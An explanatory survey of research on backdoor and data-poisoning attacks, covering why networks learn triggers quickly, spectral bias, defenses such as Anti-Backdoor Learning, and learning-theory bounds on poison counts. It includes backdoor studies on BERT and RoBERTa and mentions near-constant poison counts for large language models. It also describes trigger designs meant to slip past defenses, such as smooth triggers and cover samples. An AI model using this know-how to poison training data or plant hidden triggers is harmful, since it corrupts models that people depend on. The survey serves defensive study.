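If the trigger is simpler than the normal task, a small network should be able to learn it early. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested this by adding a second branch to a 16-layer image network. The branch had only two convolutional blocks and connected the input directly to the classifier. The network averaged the two branches' answers, and the researchers trained both branches together on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10.

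In the first few passes through the data, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the deep one under all five attacks tested. The researchers also compared the size of the loss gradient at each branch's output. At the start, the two branches had almost equal gradients on both clean and poisoned examples. Within about six passes, the gradient from poisoned examples was more than 20 times as large in the shallow branch as in the deep one for Gu's patch attack, and more than 1,000 times as large for two clean-label attacks. For clean examples, the ratio stayed close to 1.

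Shallowness may not be the only reason. The shallow branch also had an attention module, which amplifies the most informative parts of the picture. The researchers had added it to help the branch catch triggers, and their explanation of the unequal gradients depends partly on it, so the experiment does not measure the effect of simplicity alone.

The shallow branch learned the backdoor first, but under ordinary training the deep branch eventually learned it too. Zhu and colleagues wanted to remove the backdoor by discarding the shallow branch after training. With the ordinary loss alone, five attacks still succeeded between 77% and 99.9% of the time after this step. Adding four loss terms that made the branches learn different things lowered the success rate to 1.3% or less for all five attacks, while clean accuracy stayed at about 89%.

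The researchers also designed triggers that a shallow branch would find hard to learn. During the attacker's training run, these triggers worked 99.8% of the time in the deep branch and 55.6% in the shallow one. But when the researchers trained a new network with the defense, the shallow branch again learned the backdoor first, and the attack's final success rate was 0.01%.

### Triggers in the frequency domain

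Simplicity can also be defined by frequency. Any reasonably well-behaved function is a sum of waves, and one whose output changes slowly with its input is mostly low-frequency waves. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) found that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, a tendency it named spectral bias. Shah's features fit this definition too, since a rule that changes its answer four times along one input has more high-frequency content than one that changes it once.

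Images have frequencies too, which describe how quickly brightness and color change from pixel to pixel. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports spectral bias in modern image classifiers and distinguishes the frequency of the learned function from the frequency of the images. The distinction matters for backdoors because a patch with sharp edges has a lot of high-frequency image content, but a simple function may be enough to detect it.

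Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that all the triggers they examined added strong high-frequency content to images, whereas natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. A detector that used this difference caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, including images with types of trigger that were not in its training data.

They then used a trained classifier to compute a smooth trigger, repeatedly adjusting a pattern to push images toward the target class and filtering out its high frequencies. With this trigger, the attack success rate reached about 95% within one pass through the training data, when the network's training accuracy was still below 30%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the final success rate was 97.25%. But smoothing random patches and ordinary photographs produced triggers that took longer to learn and succeeded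 only 75.54% of the time on average, so smoothness alone does not make a trigger easy to learn. The computed trigger probably worked better because it resembled patterns that networks already use to recognize the target class.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, studied the frequency of the function instead. They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, with either a few unusual words or a fixed sentence as the trigger. They separated the model's outputs $y$ into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and calculated the share of each:

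$$\text{LFR} = \frac{\|y^{\text{low}}\|}{\|y\|}, \qquad \text{HFR} = \frac{\|y^{\text{high}}\|}{\|y\|}$$

On reviews with the trigger, the low-frequency share stayed near 1, and the high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of its value on clean reviews. The model also fitted the triggered reviews sooner than the clean ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that spectral bias explains why language models learn backdoors so easily.

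This conclusion may be too strong. All triggered reviews have the same label, so a model that has learned the backdoor gives nearly the same output for all of them. A constant function has the lowest possible frequency, however hard the trigger is to recognize, so the measurement doesn't show that the model detects the trigger in a simple way. *SynGhost* (2024) found similar low-frequency outputs for triggers that consist of a sentence structure, and the same doubt applies.

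Wu and colleagues also built a defense that lowers the effective frequency of the normal task, so that training no longer favors the backdoor. It reduced the average success rate of several attacks to below 15%. But the defense also limited how much of the model could change and used a few dozen trusted examples to steer training, so the reduction is not clear evidence for the frequency explanation.

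The explanation has remained popular. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) applied a frequency transform to the gradient of each training example and found that clean and poisoned examples formed separate clusters. *ProtegoFed* (2026) again attributes fast backdoor learning to a low-frequency rule that maps many inputs to one output.

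*FreqDoor* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, is hard to interpret for another reason. It limited the trigger in already backdoored models to low, middle or high image frequencies. In one model, the success rates were 50.4%, 4.0% and 3.2%, respectively. But judging by the reported measure of image quality, the low-frequency trigger's average squared change to the image was about 70 times that of the high-frequency trigger, so the models may have responded to the size of the change rather than its frequency.

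### Complex triggers

Many effective triggers are not simple patterns. The WaNet attack (2021) slightly warps the whole image, and the Dynamic attack (2020) uses a different pattern for each image. For text, attackers have used a particular sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, which a model cannot detect from a single word. If networks learn backdoors because triggers are simple, these attacks should work badly.

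More complex triggers also work well. In Zhu and colleagues' undefended networks, with 10% of the training images poisoned, the warped trigger succeeded 92% of the time and the input-specific one 85%, compared with 99.9% for a fixed patch. These differences are too small to support a strict version of the shortcut explanation. Gu's harder digit attack, in which the network had to combine the trigger with the digit, raises a similar problem.

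A trigger's complexity did affect which part of the network learned it. Zhu and colleagues needed all four additional loss terms to confine the warped and input-specific triggers to the shallow branch. When they left out any one term, these attacks still succeeded at least 65% of the time, and sometimes 84% or more, whereas some incomplete versions of the defense stopped a blended pattern completely. They suggest that the shallow branch takes longer to form a stable detector for a complex trigger, which gives the deep branch time to learn it too.

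A defender of the simplicity explanation can reply that a warp that affects every image in the same way may still be easier to detect than the difference between a cat and a dog, and that one rule for detecting it is still simpler than hundreds of exceptions. This is plausible, but it becomes circular if the only evidence that a trigger is simple is that networks learn it. Building on the parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues, researchers could measure simplicity independently by finding the smallest network able to detect each trigger, then check whether triggers that need larger networks also need more poisoned examples.

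### Whether simplicity bias is fixed

Later research suggests that the strength of shortcut bias depends on a network's design, though Hermann and colleagues regard the bias itself as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered the bias by changing the activation function. Most networks in early backdoor research use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Teney and colleagues searched automatically for alternatives. An inner loop trained a network with a given activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function so that newly trained networks would do better on data outside their training set. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training examples.

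For image classification, the search brought almost no improvement. Starting from ReLU, it ended with a smooth variant very similar to one already in common use. On tasks that required predicting a number, new activation functions improved accuracy by helping networks learn more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between simple neural networks and decision trees. In experiments on shortcut learning, different activation functions led networks to learn different features of the same images.

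Other studies also suggest that the bias is adjustable, though they do not fully agree on how. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), ReLU weakens spectral bias because its sharp bend helps networks represent non-smooth functions. Teney and colleagues, by contrast, treat ReLU as a main cause of simplicity bias. Both can be right if the first study compares ReLU with smoother activation functions and the second with more irregular ones. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) proves that some specially designed networks have no preference for low frequencies, and that others learn the lowest frequency most slowly.

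These results make it easier to test whether simplicity bias explains backdoors. If the bias is the reason a few poisoned examples are enough, then changing a network's activation function while keeping the data the same should change how many it needs. Weakening the bias may not be a good defense for image classifiers, however, since the search by Teney and colleagues found that ordinary image classification is the task the bias suits best.

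## Whether poisoned examples are learned faster than clean ones, from 2021

If a trigger is an easier cue than the content of a picture, networks should learn poisoned examples before clean ones. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, instead reported that networks early in training are more accurate on clean examples than on corrupted ones. They saw this with random and systematic label errors, with an image generator trained on a mixture of digits and clothing, and with a backdoor. Three years later, Li and colleagues found that networks learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones in nine backdoor attacks.

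Both groups used what they had seen to build a defense that worked, even though one defense treats a low loss early in training as a sign that an example is clean and the other as a sign that it is poisoned.

### Two opposite defenses

Shen and Sanghavi tried to minimize the trimmed loss, which is the total loss on the best-fitting part of the training set. If $\alpha$ is the share of the $n$ examples to keep, the aim is to find

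$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor} \; \sum_{i\in S} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Searching over all subsets $S$ is usually impractical, so they trained a network, kept the examples with the lowest loss, trained a new network on those, and repeated the process.

The backdoor test used 250 CIFAR-10 images, each marked with an L or X shape and relabeled from one class to another. With $\alpha = 0.98$, each training round discarded the 1,000 images with the highest loss. Four short rounds followed by a full one lowered the attack success rate from over 96% to at most 1.3% in four poisoned datasets, while clean accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point. The method did poorly when the early rounds ran in full.

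Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained WideResNet-16-1, a narrower version of the network in the earlier study. For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs (full passes through the training data). After two epochs, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero for six attacks. The other three were SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to the image, and two attacks that work through the network's internal features. These three also had the lowest final success rates, though two still exceeded 99%.

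Li and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are learned faster, and that an attacker can hardly avoid this. A trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need more poisoned examples. Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, repeated the comparison with two of the attacks, using the same network and poisoning rate. They measured training accuracy instead of loss, and at first it was higher on poisoned examples than on clean ones.

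Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Shen and Sanghavi having tested only simple attacks of the BadNets type. But BadNets was one of the six fast attacks in Li and colleagues' own experiment. The poisoning rate is a more likely reason, since Shen and Sanghavi's 250 poisoned images were only 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found that the loss on BadNets examples fell more slowly at a poisoning rate of 1% or 5% than at 10%.

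### How Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the gap

Simply discarding low-loss examples early in training would not be enough, according to Li and colleagues. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss even when the average is low, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples have a low loss too. Their method therefore has three stages:

1. For 20 epochs, training lowers an example's loss only while it is above a threshold $\gamma$ and raises it again if it falls below. The training objective is $\text{sign}(L-\gamma)\cdot L$, with $\gamma = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the label. This stops clean examples from reaching a very low loss. Poisoned examples slip below the threshold anyway, which the researchers attribute to the speed at which their loss falls.
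2. The defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. After 60 epochs of ordinary training on the whole dataset, which restores clean accuracy, the network spends 20 epochs unlearning the backdoor. Training now raises the loss on the isolated examples and lowers it on the others.

With BadNets on CIFAR-10, 100% of the isolated examples were poisoned when the threshold was used, compared with 26% without it. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the full method lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher than without a defense. The method did worst against an attack that combines features of existing classes, which still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

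The unlearning results also suggest that the network does not memorize each poisoned image separately. The method isolated 500 of the 5,000 poisoned examples in the training set. Deleting those 500 and training a new network left the BadNets success rate at 100%, because the other 4,500 were enough to teach the backdoor. Raising the loss on the same 500 lowered the rate to 3%, even though the other 4,500 remained in the training set. If the network had memorized each image separately, unlearning a tenth of them should have had little effect on the rest.

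Several later defenses also start from the early gap in loss. For example, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes *Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data* (2024) as an attempt to isolate fewer clean examples by mistake.

### Why poisoned examples can be faster

The usual explanation is that poisoned examples all change the network in the same direction, while clean examples partly cancel out. A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a network computes its score for "airplane" by adding up the outputs of several detectors, each multiplied by a weight. With the standard loss for classification, each example pushes the weight of detector $j$ by an amount proportional to

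$$(y - p)\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the detector's output, $p$ is the probability the network gives to "airplane", and $y$ is 1 if the label is "airplane" and 0 otherwise. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 for every image at the start of training.

Suppose a detector outputs 1 for a blue background and 0 otherwise. Of 1,000 clean images, 100 show airplanes. Blue backgrounds appear in 60 of the airplane images and 180 of the others. Each blue airplane image raises the weight by 0.9, and each of the other blue images lowers it by 0.1. The net change is $60 \times 0.9 - 180 \times 0.1 = 36$.

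If we now add 100 poisoned images labeled "airplane", none with a blue background, and a detector that outputs 1 for the trigger, each poisoned image pushes the trigger's weight up by 0.9. No image pushes it down, so the total push is 90, and the network learns the trigger 2.5 times as fast as the blue background. As $p$ rises toward 1 on the poisoned images, their push shrinks, so their loss drops steeply and then levels off.

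With 10 poisoned images, about 1% of the data, the total push on the trigger's weight is 9, a quarter of the push on the weight for blue backgrounds. Each poisoned image still has as much influence as before, but there are too few for the network to learn the trigger first.

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues measured this agreement with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to parameter $j$, which differs from example to example, the ratio for that parameter is

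$$\text{GSNR}_j = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[g_j])^2}{\text{Var}[g_j]}$$

A high value means most examples produce a similar change. For the 240 images with a blue background in the calculation above, the average push is 0.15 and the variance is 0.1875, so the ratio is 0.12. The pushes on the trigger's weight are identical, so their ratio is infinite. If they varied a little, split equally among 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio would be about 120.

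Wu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the blended attack and averaged the ratio over all parameters. At every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, the ratio was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones, especially in the early epochs. The gradients from poisoned examples were also larger.

These measurements fit the explanation, but part of the difference arises because the poisoned examples all had one label, while the clean examples had ten. Comparing poisoned examples with clean examples from a single class would show how much of the agreement comes from the trigger and how much from the shared label.

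Poisoned examples can also interfere with learning from clean ones. Training on an image of a frog labeled "airplane" undoes some of what the network has learned about frogs. Wu and colleagues note in their study of BERT that the gradients from poisoned and clean text often conflict, so their defense used trusted examples to guide training.

That study attributed fast learning to spectral bias rather than to agreement between gradients. The two explanations are hard to separate because a single target label both simplifies the function and makes the gradients agree. An attack with several target labels, such as the one in which Gu and colleagues raised each digit's label by one, could help separate them. If the network still learned the poisoned examples early, a shared label could not be the whole reason.

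### When networks learn clean examples first

Wu and colleagues found that networks learned poisoned examples quickly in most of their image experiments, and faster with higher poisoning rates and stronger triggers. With the BadNets attack, however, the loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones in some settings, although the finished backdoor worked well. The researchers suspect that data augmentation caused this, because the random cropping and other changes that many training programs apply to images may destroy a small trigger patch. Li and colleagues had left augmentation out when they measured the attacks because it hinders backdoors.

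Low poisoning rates also slow the learning of a backdoor. At a rate of 0.1% in *BackdoorBench*, the gradients from poisoned examples were still large and in agreement, but the examples were too few to dominate the updates. Wu and colleagues also counted how often the network forgot a training example, meaning that it predicted the example's label in one epoch but not in the next. It forgot poisoned examples less often than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were both high enough.

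This can make Anti-Backdoor Learning fail completely. Wu and colleagues tested it against the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 examples it isolated were poisoned, but at 5% none were. The 10% case is unusual because 5,000 poisoned images make up the entire target class in CIFAR-10. Every image with that label then has the trigger, which makes the trigger an exceptionally reliable cue.

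Yet Li and colleagues report that their defense works even at a poisoning rate of 1%. It lowered the success rate of the same clean-label attack from 54% to zero, and those of four dirty-label attacks from over 97% to between 3% and 13%. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so whether the defense fails probably depends on more than the poisoning rate.

Attackers can also deliberately slow the learning of poisoned examples. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) studied cover samples, which are training images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. A poisoned image of a frog labeled "airplane" strengthens the link between the trigger and "airplane", while a cover image of a frog labeled "frog" weakens it. With cover samples in the training set, the network learned clean examples before poisoned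 ones.

Guo and colleagues therefore combined two defenses. One removes examples whose label differs from the network's prediction, which works if the network learns clean examples first. The other makes the network unlearn examples whose internal features are far from those of trusted images, which works if the backdoor is strong. With ten trusted images per class, the combination kept the success rates of three test attacks below 10%. Each earlier defense they compared left at least one of these attacks above 60%.

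Pre-trained language models, which learn from large amounts of text before they are trained for a particular task, are another exception. When Zhu, Qin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on poisoned text in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), the model learned the normal task first and the trigger later. Training for one or two epochs instead of ten usually lowered the attack success rate considerably and had little effect on clean accuracy. It helped much less when the trigger was a sentence structure and the task was sorting news articles by topic. The researchers suggest that this trigger was easy to learn because it changed the articles so much.

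Pre-training may matter because the model already has features useful for the normal task and mostly needs to learn how to connect them to the labels. Research on images offers some support. One defense, which Guo and colleagues describe in their review of earlier methods, first trains a network's internal features without labels and then trains only its last layers with labels. That network fits clean examples better than poisoned ones, so the defense treats examples with high loss as suspicious, as Shen and Sanghavi did.

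Pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, however, because BERT is also pre-trained and it learned triggered movie reviews sooner than clean ones. The RoBERTa experiments included the same reviews and also used unusual words as triggers, so neither the task nor the type of trigger explains the difference. The poisoning rate or the size of the training steps may explain it.

A network can learn a backdoor even when it learns the poisoned examples after the clean ones. In Shen and Sanghavi's experiments, ordinary training produced attack success rates above 96% despite this order. Gradients could explain this. Once a network fits the clean images well, they hardly change its weights, while poisoned images with a high loss still produce gradients of nearly full size. A small group of consistent examples can then determine much of what the network learns next. Early learning of poisoned examples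 is therefore a sign of a strong attack, but it can't explain why a few are enough.

### What determines the order in theory

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) worked out when a simple network learns the trigger before the ordinary features. They assume artificial images made of $P$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch contains one of $K$ equally common features, with a plus sign in one class and a minus sign in the other, and the remaining patches contain noise. Out of $n$ training images, the attacker chooses $n_{po}$ from the non-target class, replaces a noise patch in each with the trigger $v$, and changes its label to the target class.

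The network has one layer of $C$ filters. It applies every filter $w_c$ to every patch $x^p$ and adds up the results:

$$F(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \phi(\langle w_c, x^p\rangle)$$

The sign of $F(x)$ is the network's answer. The activation function $\phi(z)$ equals $z^3/3$ for $z$ between −1 and 1 and is a straight line outside that range.

Let $g = \langle w_c, v\rangle$ be a filter's response to the trigger. Early in training, leaving out constants, it grows according to

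$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{n_{po}}{n}\,\|v\|^2\, g^2$$

Here $\|v\|$ is the norm of the trigger, a measure of its strength. Because growth depends on the square of $g$, the response increases slowly at first and then very quickly. Its starting value is about $\sigma_0\|v\|$, where $\sigma_0$ sets the size of the random starting weights. Solving the equation gives the time $T_v$ needed to learn the trigger. The same calculation gives the time $T_u$ for an ordinary feature $u$, which appears in about $n/K$ images:

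$$T_v \approx \frac{n}{n_{po}\,\sigma_0\|v\|^3}, \qquad T_u \approx \frac{K}{\sigma_0\|u\|^3}$$

The network learns the trigger well before the ordinary features if

$$\frac{n_{po}}{n}\cdot K\cdot\left(\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}\right)^{3} \gg 1$$

The left side contains the three quantities that Li and Liu identify as decisive: the poisoning rate, the number of ordinary features, and the strength of the trigger relative to a feature. The number of features matters because the clean images are divided among them. With ten features and a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger and a feature are learned equally fast when the trigger is about 2.2 times as strong. At a rate of 0.1%, the trigger must be about 4.6 times as strong. With 100 features and a rate of 1%, it only needs to be as strong as a feature.

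Li and Liu prove that the network reaches a high attack success rate before it reaches high clean accuracy, under a somewhat stricter condition that uses the square of the trigger's strength instead of the cube. Learning the ordinary features takes the same order of magnitude of time with or without poisoning, which fits the small effect of backdoors on clean accuracy. After the network has learned both the trigger and the ordinary features, the trigger still determines the network's prediction on images that contain it. Each poisoned image contains an ordinary feature of its true class, so the network can fit the false label only if its response to the trigger outweighs its response to that feature.

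The formula is consistent with both original findings. Moving from Shen and Sanghavi's poisoning rate to that of Li and colleagues multiplies the left side by 20, which could be enough to reverse the order of learning. But the proof assumes that the trigger does not overlap with any ordinary feature and that $nP^2K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. Real images do not meet these assumptions. A whole CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, whose square root is about 55, while the training set has 50,000 images.

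Li and Liu's experiments agree with the general pattern. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, poisoned examples had larger gradients than clean ones in the first five epochs, and their loss fell faster. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% halved the time until the success rate stayed above 95%. If learning time were proportional to $n/n_{po}$, it would have fallen to a fifth.

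## Spare capacity as a mathematical condition for backdoors, from 2021

Li and Liu's analysis depends on a trigger that does not overlap with any ordinary feature. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum had already shown why this separation matters. Their analysis leaves out how training works. Under their assumptions, a backdoor is possible exactly when the models a learner can choose from include one that is right on all real data but wrong on triggered inputs.

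### Two kinds of memorization

Researchers use the word "memorization" for two abilities. One is fitting individual examples that follow no pattern, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did with random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, studied this ability by comparing networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. In one test, they trained a simple network on handwritten digits for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points. The network consistently got many of the real images right and others wrong, but when the inputs were random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorize the rest later.

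Memorizing single examples can be useful. According to the long-tail theory, which Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested in 2020, unusual examples make up a large share of real data, so a model has to memorize them to do well on new data. A network that has memorized one photograph of a rare dog breed may recognize the breed in another photograph.

To learn a backdoor, a network has to learn a second rule for a whole region of inputs that never occur in real data, and still follow the original rule everywhere else. Manoj and Blum therefore measure how many such regions a class of models can learn separate rules for, on top of its intended task.

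### The attacker's goal

Manoj and Blum consider problems with two classes, +1 and −1. Real inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a true classifier $h^*$ gives each input its correct label. The learner chooses a classifier from a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, that includes $h^*$.

The attacker adds the trigger with a patch function, which turns an input $x$ into $\text{patch}(x)$. The patch must leave the true label of real inputs unchanged, so $h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$, where $h^*$ is the true classifier. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The attacker knows the data distribution and $h^*$, chooses a target label $t$, and draws $m$ random examples of the other class. The attacker then adds the trigger to these examples, labels them $t$, and puts them in the training set.

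The learner uses empirical risk minimization, which means picking a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training set. For the attack to succeed, $\mathcal{H}$ must contain a classifier that fits all the clean and poisoned examples. The learned classifier $\hat{h}$ must also satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(\text{patch}(x)) = t \mid h^*(x) \neq t\right] \geq 1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$$

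The left side is the attack success rate, $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the failure rate the attacker tolerates, and $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky draw of examples. This must hold however many clean examples the learner has. With enough clean examples, the learned classifier will also be accurate on clean inputs.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, and the only real inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The true label is the sign of the first number. A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. The trigger adds 3 to the second number, which turns (1, 0) into (1, 3) without changing its true label.

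Two classifiers give the following sums:

| Weights | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 3), with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Both are correct on all real inputs, but the one with weights (1, −1) misclassifies the triggered input. The second number in a real input is always 0, so $w_2$ never affects the answer there and real data provide no reason to prefer either one.

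A single poisoned example, (1, 3) with the label −1, is enough to create the backdoor, because any classifier that fits the training set must now have $w_1 > 0$ and $w_1 + 3w_2 < 0$. A million more clean examples would not change this, since none of them restricts $w_2$. The second weight resembles a dormant neuron, which clean data also do not constrain.

### Memorization capacity and the two theorems

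The memorization capacity of $\mathcal{H}$ on top of $h^*$ is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate regions $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ that the set can label in any combination without making mistakes on real data. For every choice of labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, the set must contain a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

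Only regions that a trigger can produce matter for backdoors. Each consists of all real inputs from the non-target class with the trigger added. The two-dimensional example has one such region, the point (1, 3). Weights (1, 0) label it +1 and weights (1, −1) label it −1, so the capacity is 1.

Manoj and Blum prove that a capacity of at least 1 on such regions is enough for a backdoor attack. If classifiers in the set can give the triggered region either label, the set contains one that fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly. Training may produce a different classifier that also fits them. But by a standard result in learning theory, any classifier in the set that fits enough random examples from one source will make few errors on new examples from that source. Manoj and Blum apply this result separately to the clean and poisoned examples, which shows that the learned classifier is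 accurate on new clean inputs and gives the target label to most new inputs with the trigger.

They also prove that a capacity of at least 1 is necessary. Suppose an attack can reach any desired success rate and any desired clean accuracy. If triggered inputs made up 1% of real data, the backdoored classifier would get nearly all of them wrong, so its clean accuracy could not rise much above 99%. Triggered inputs must therefore have probability zero in real data. The true classifier and the backdoored classifier give these inputs opposite labels, so the set of classifiers includes both labelings and has a capacity of at least 1.

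The requirement of probability zero makes this second theorem narrower than it sounds. Real stop signs occasionally have stickers on them. An attacker could still use a sticker as a trigger and accept a few errors on clean images, but that attack would not count as a success under the theorem.

The theorems offer an explanation for two of the facts about backdoors. Clean accuracy barely changes because the second rule applies only where there are no real data, and the backdoor works on new inputs because the poisoned examples are a random sample of the region it covers. There is some evidence that triggered images do lie outside the real data. Zeng and colleagues' detector, for instance, recognized them by their unnatural frequencies.

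### Which models have spare capacity

Linear classifiers have spare capacity whenever the data leave some dimensions unused. If each input has $d$ numbers but real inputs vary in only $s$ independent directions, the memorization capacity is at least $d-s$. An attacker can place a separate trigger in each unused direction.

The attacker does not even need to know which directions are unused. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any small set of directions. If real data vary in 10 directions out of 10,000, only about 3% of the length of a random trigger typically lies within them, because $\sqrt{10/10{,}000} \approx 0.03$. This part does no harm to the attack if it is shorter than the margin $\gamma$, the smallest distance between a real input and the true decision boundary, because it is then too short to change any true label. Manoj and Blum proved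 that a random trigger of length 1 works with high probability if $d$ is at least a constant times

$$\frac{s\log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj (2025) improved the condition to $(s+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$. With $s = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, this lowers the required number of dimensions by a factor of about 11.

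Linear classifiers have no spare capacity if real data fill a solid convex region that extends to both sides of the decision boundary, with some probability in every small part of it. Two different linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin disagree on a wedge of that region, and some real data fall in the wedge. In the two-dimensional example, if real inputs filled a disk around (0, 0), the weights (1, −1) would misclassify a quarter of the disk, so the backdoor would show up as ordinary errors. The result is specific to linear classifiers, which cannot change their answers in one small area without changing them elsewhere.

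More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when real data cover every possible input. Manoj and Blum show this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and classifiers that may switch between +1 and −1 a limited number of times. If the true classifier switches $s$ times and the learner allows $d$ switches, the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. Mislabeling a single number takes two switches, one to leave the correct label and one to return to it, and a real input has zero probability of being exactly that number. This example is a weak model of a real trigger because the patch would have to turn every input of a class into one of a few exact numbers, erasing all of its content.

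Photographs fit none of these cases exactly, because they vary at least slightly in almost every direction in the space of images, though much more in some directions than in others. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) tested triggers in different directions on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack worked best along directions in which the training images vary little. Almost unused directions therefore seem to work well for backdoor triggers, although the theorems do not cover them.

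### The bound on the poison count

The number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. For the linear classifiers in the two-dimensional example it is 2, since weights of (±1, ±1) produce all four labelings of the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), while no three points allow all eight. Memorization capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, because taking one point from each of the $k$ regions gives $k$ points that $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every way.

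Manoj and Blum prove that the attack works if the poison count is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}$$

The formula does not include the amount of clean data, so the same number of poisoned samples remains enough as the training set grows, even though the poisoning rate falls toward zero. This fits the later finding of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

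A small change to the two-dimensional example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the first number varies evenly between 1 and 5 in one class and between −5 and −1 in the other. A poisoned example (2, 3) with the label −1 forces the classifier to mislabel every triggered input with a first number of 2 or less, but an input such as (5, 3) may still get its correct label. With more poisoned examples, the largest first number among them sets this cutoff. If there are $m$ of them, the share of triggered inputs beyond the cutoff is $1/(m+1)$ on average. Nineteen poisoned examples therefore keep the average failure rate at or below 5%, regardless of the number of clean examples.

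For deep networks, the formula gives numbers that are far too high. If a network can label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in any way, as the random-label experiments suggest, its VC dimension is at least 50,000. With a tolerated failure rate of 5%, and again leaving out the constant, the formula gives at least a million poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues needed about 75. Both results can be true because the formula gives a number that is certain to be enough, and fewer may also work. The formula explains why the number needed does not have to grow with the dataset, but it doesn't explain why that number is so small. Manoj and Blum note that VC dimension arguments cannot explain how neural networks generalize to new data.

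### Learners that do more than minimize errors

The two theorems assume a learner that minimizes only the number of training errors. A learner that also limits the size of the weights can sometimes detect the attack. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the sum must be at least 1 or at most −1, depending on the correct label. The clean points alone need a weight vector of length 1, and adding the poisoned example (1, 3) raises this to about 1.2. A weaker trigger that adds only 0.5 gives the poisoned example (1, 0.5), which requires a length of about 4.1. A learner that kept the weight vector short could not fit this poisoned data, and the remaining training errors would be a sign that something was wrong. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for linear classifiers and triggers no longer than the margin.

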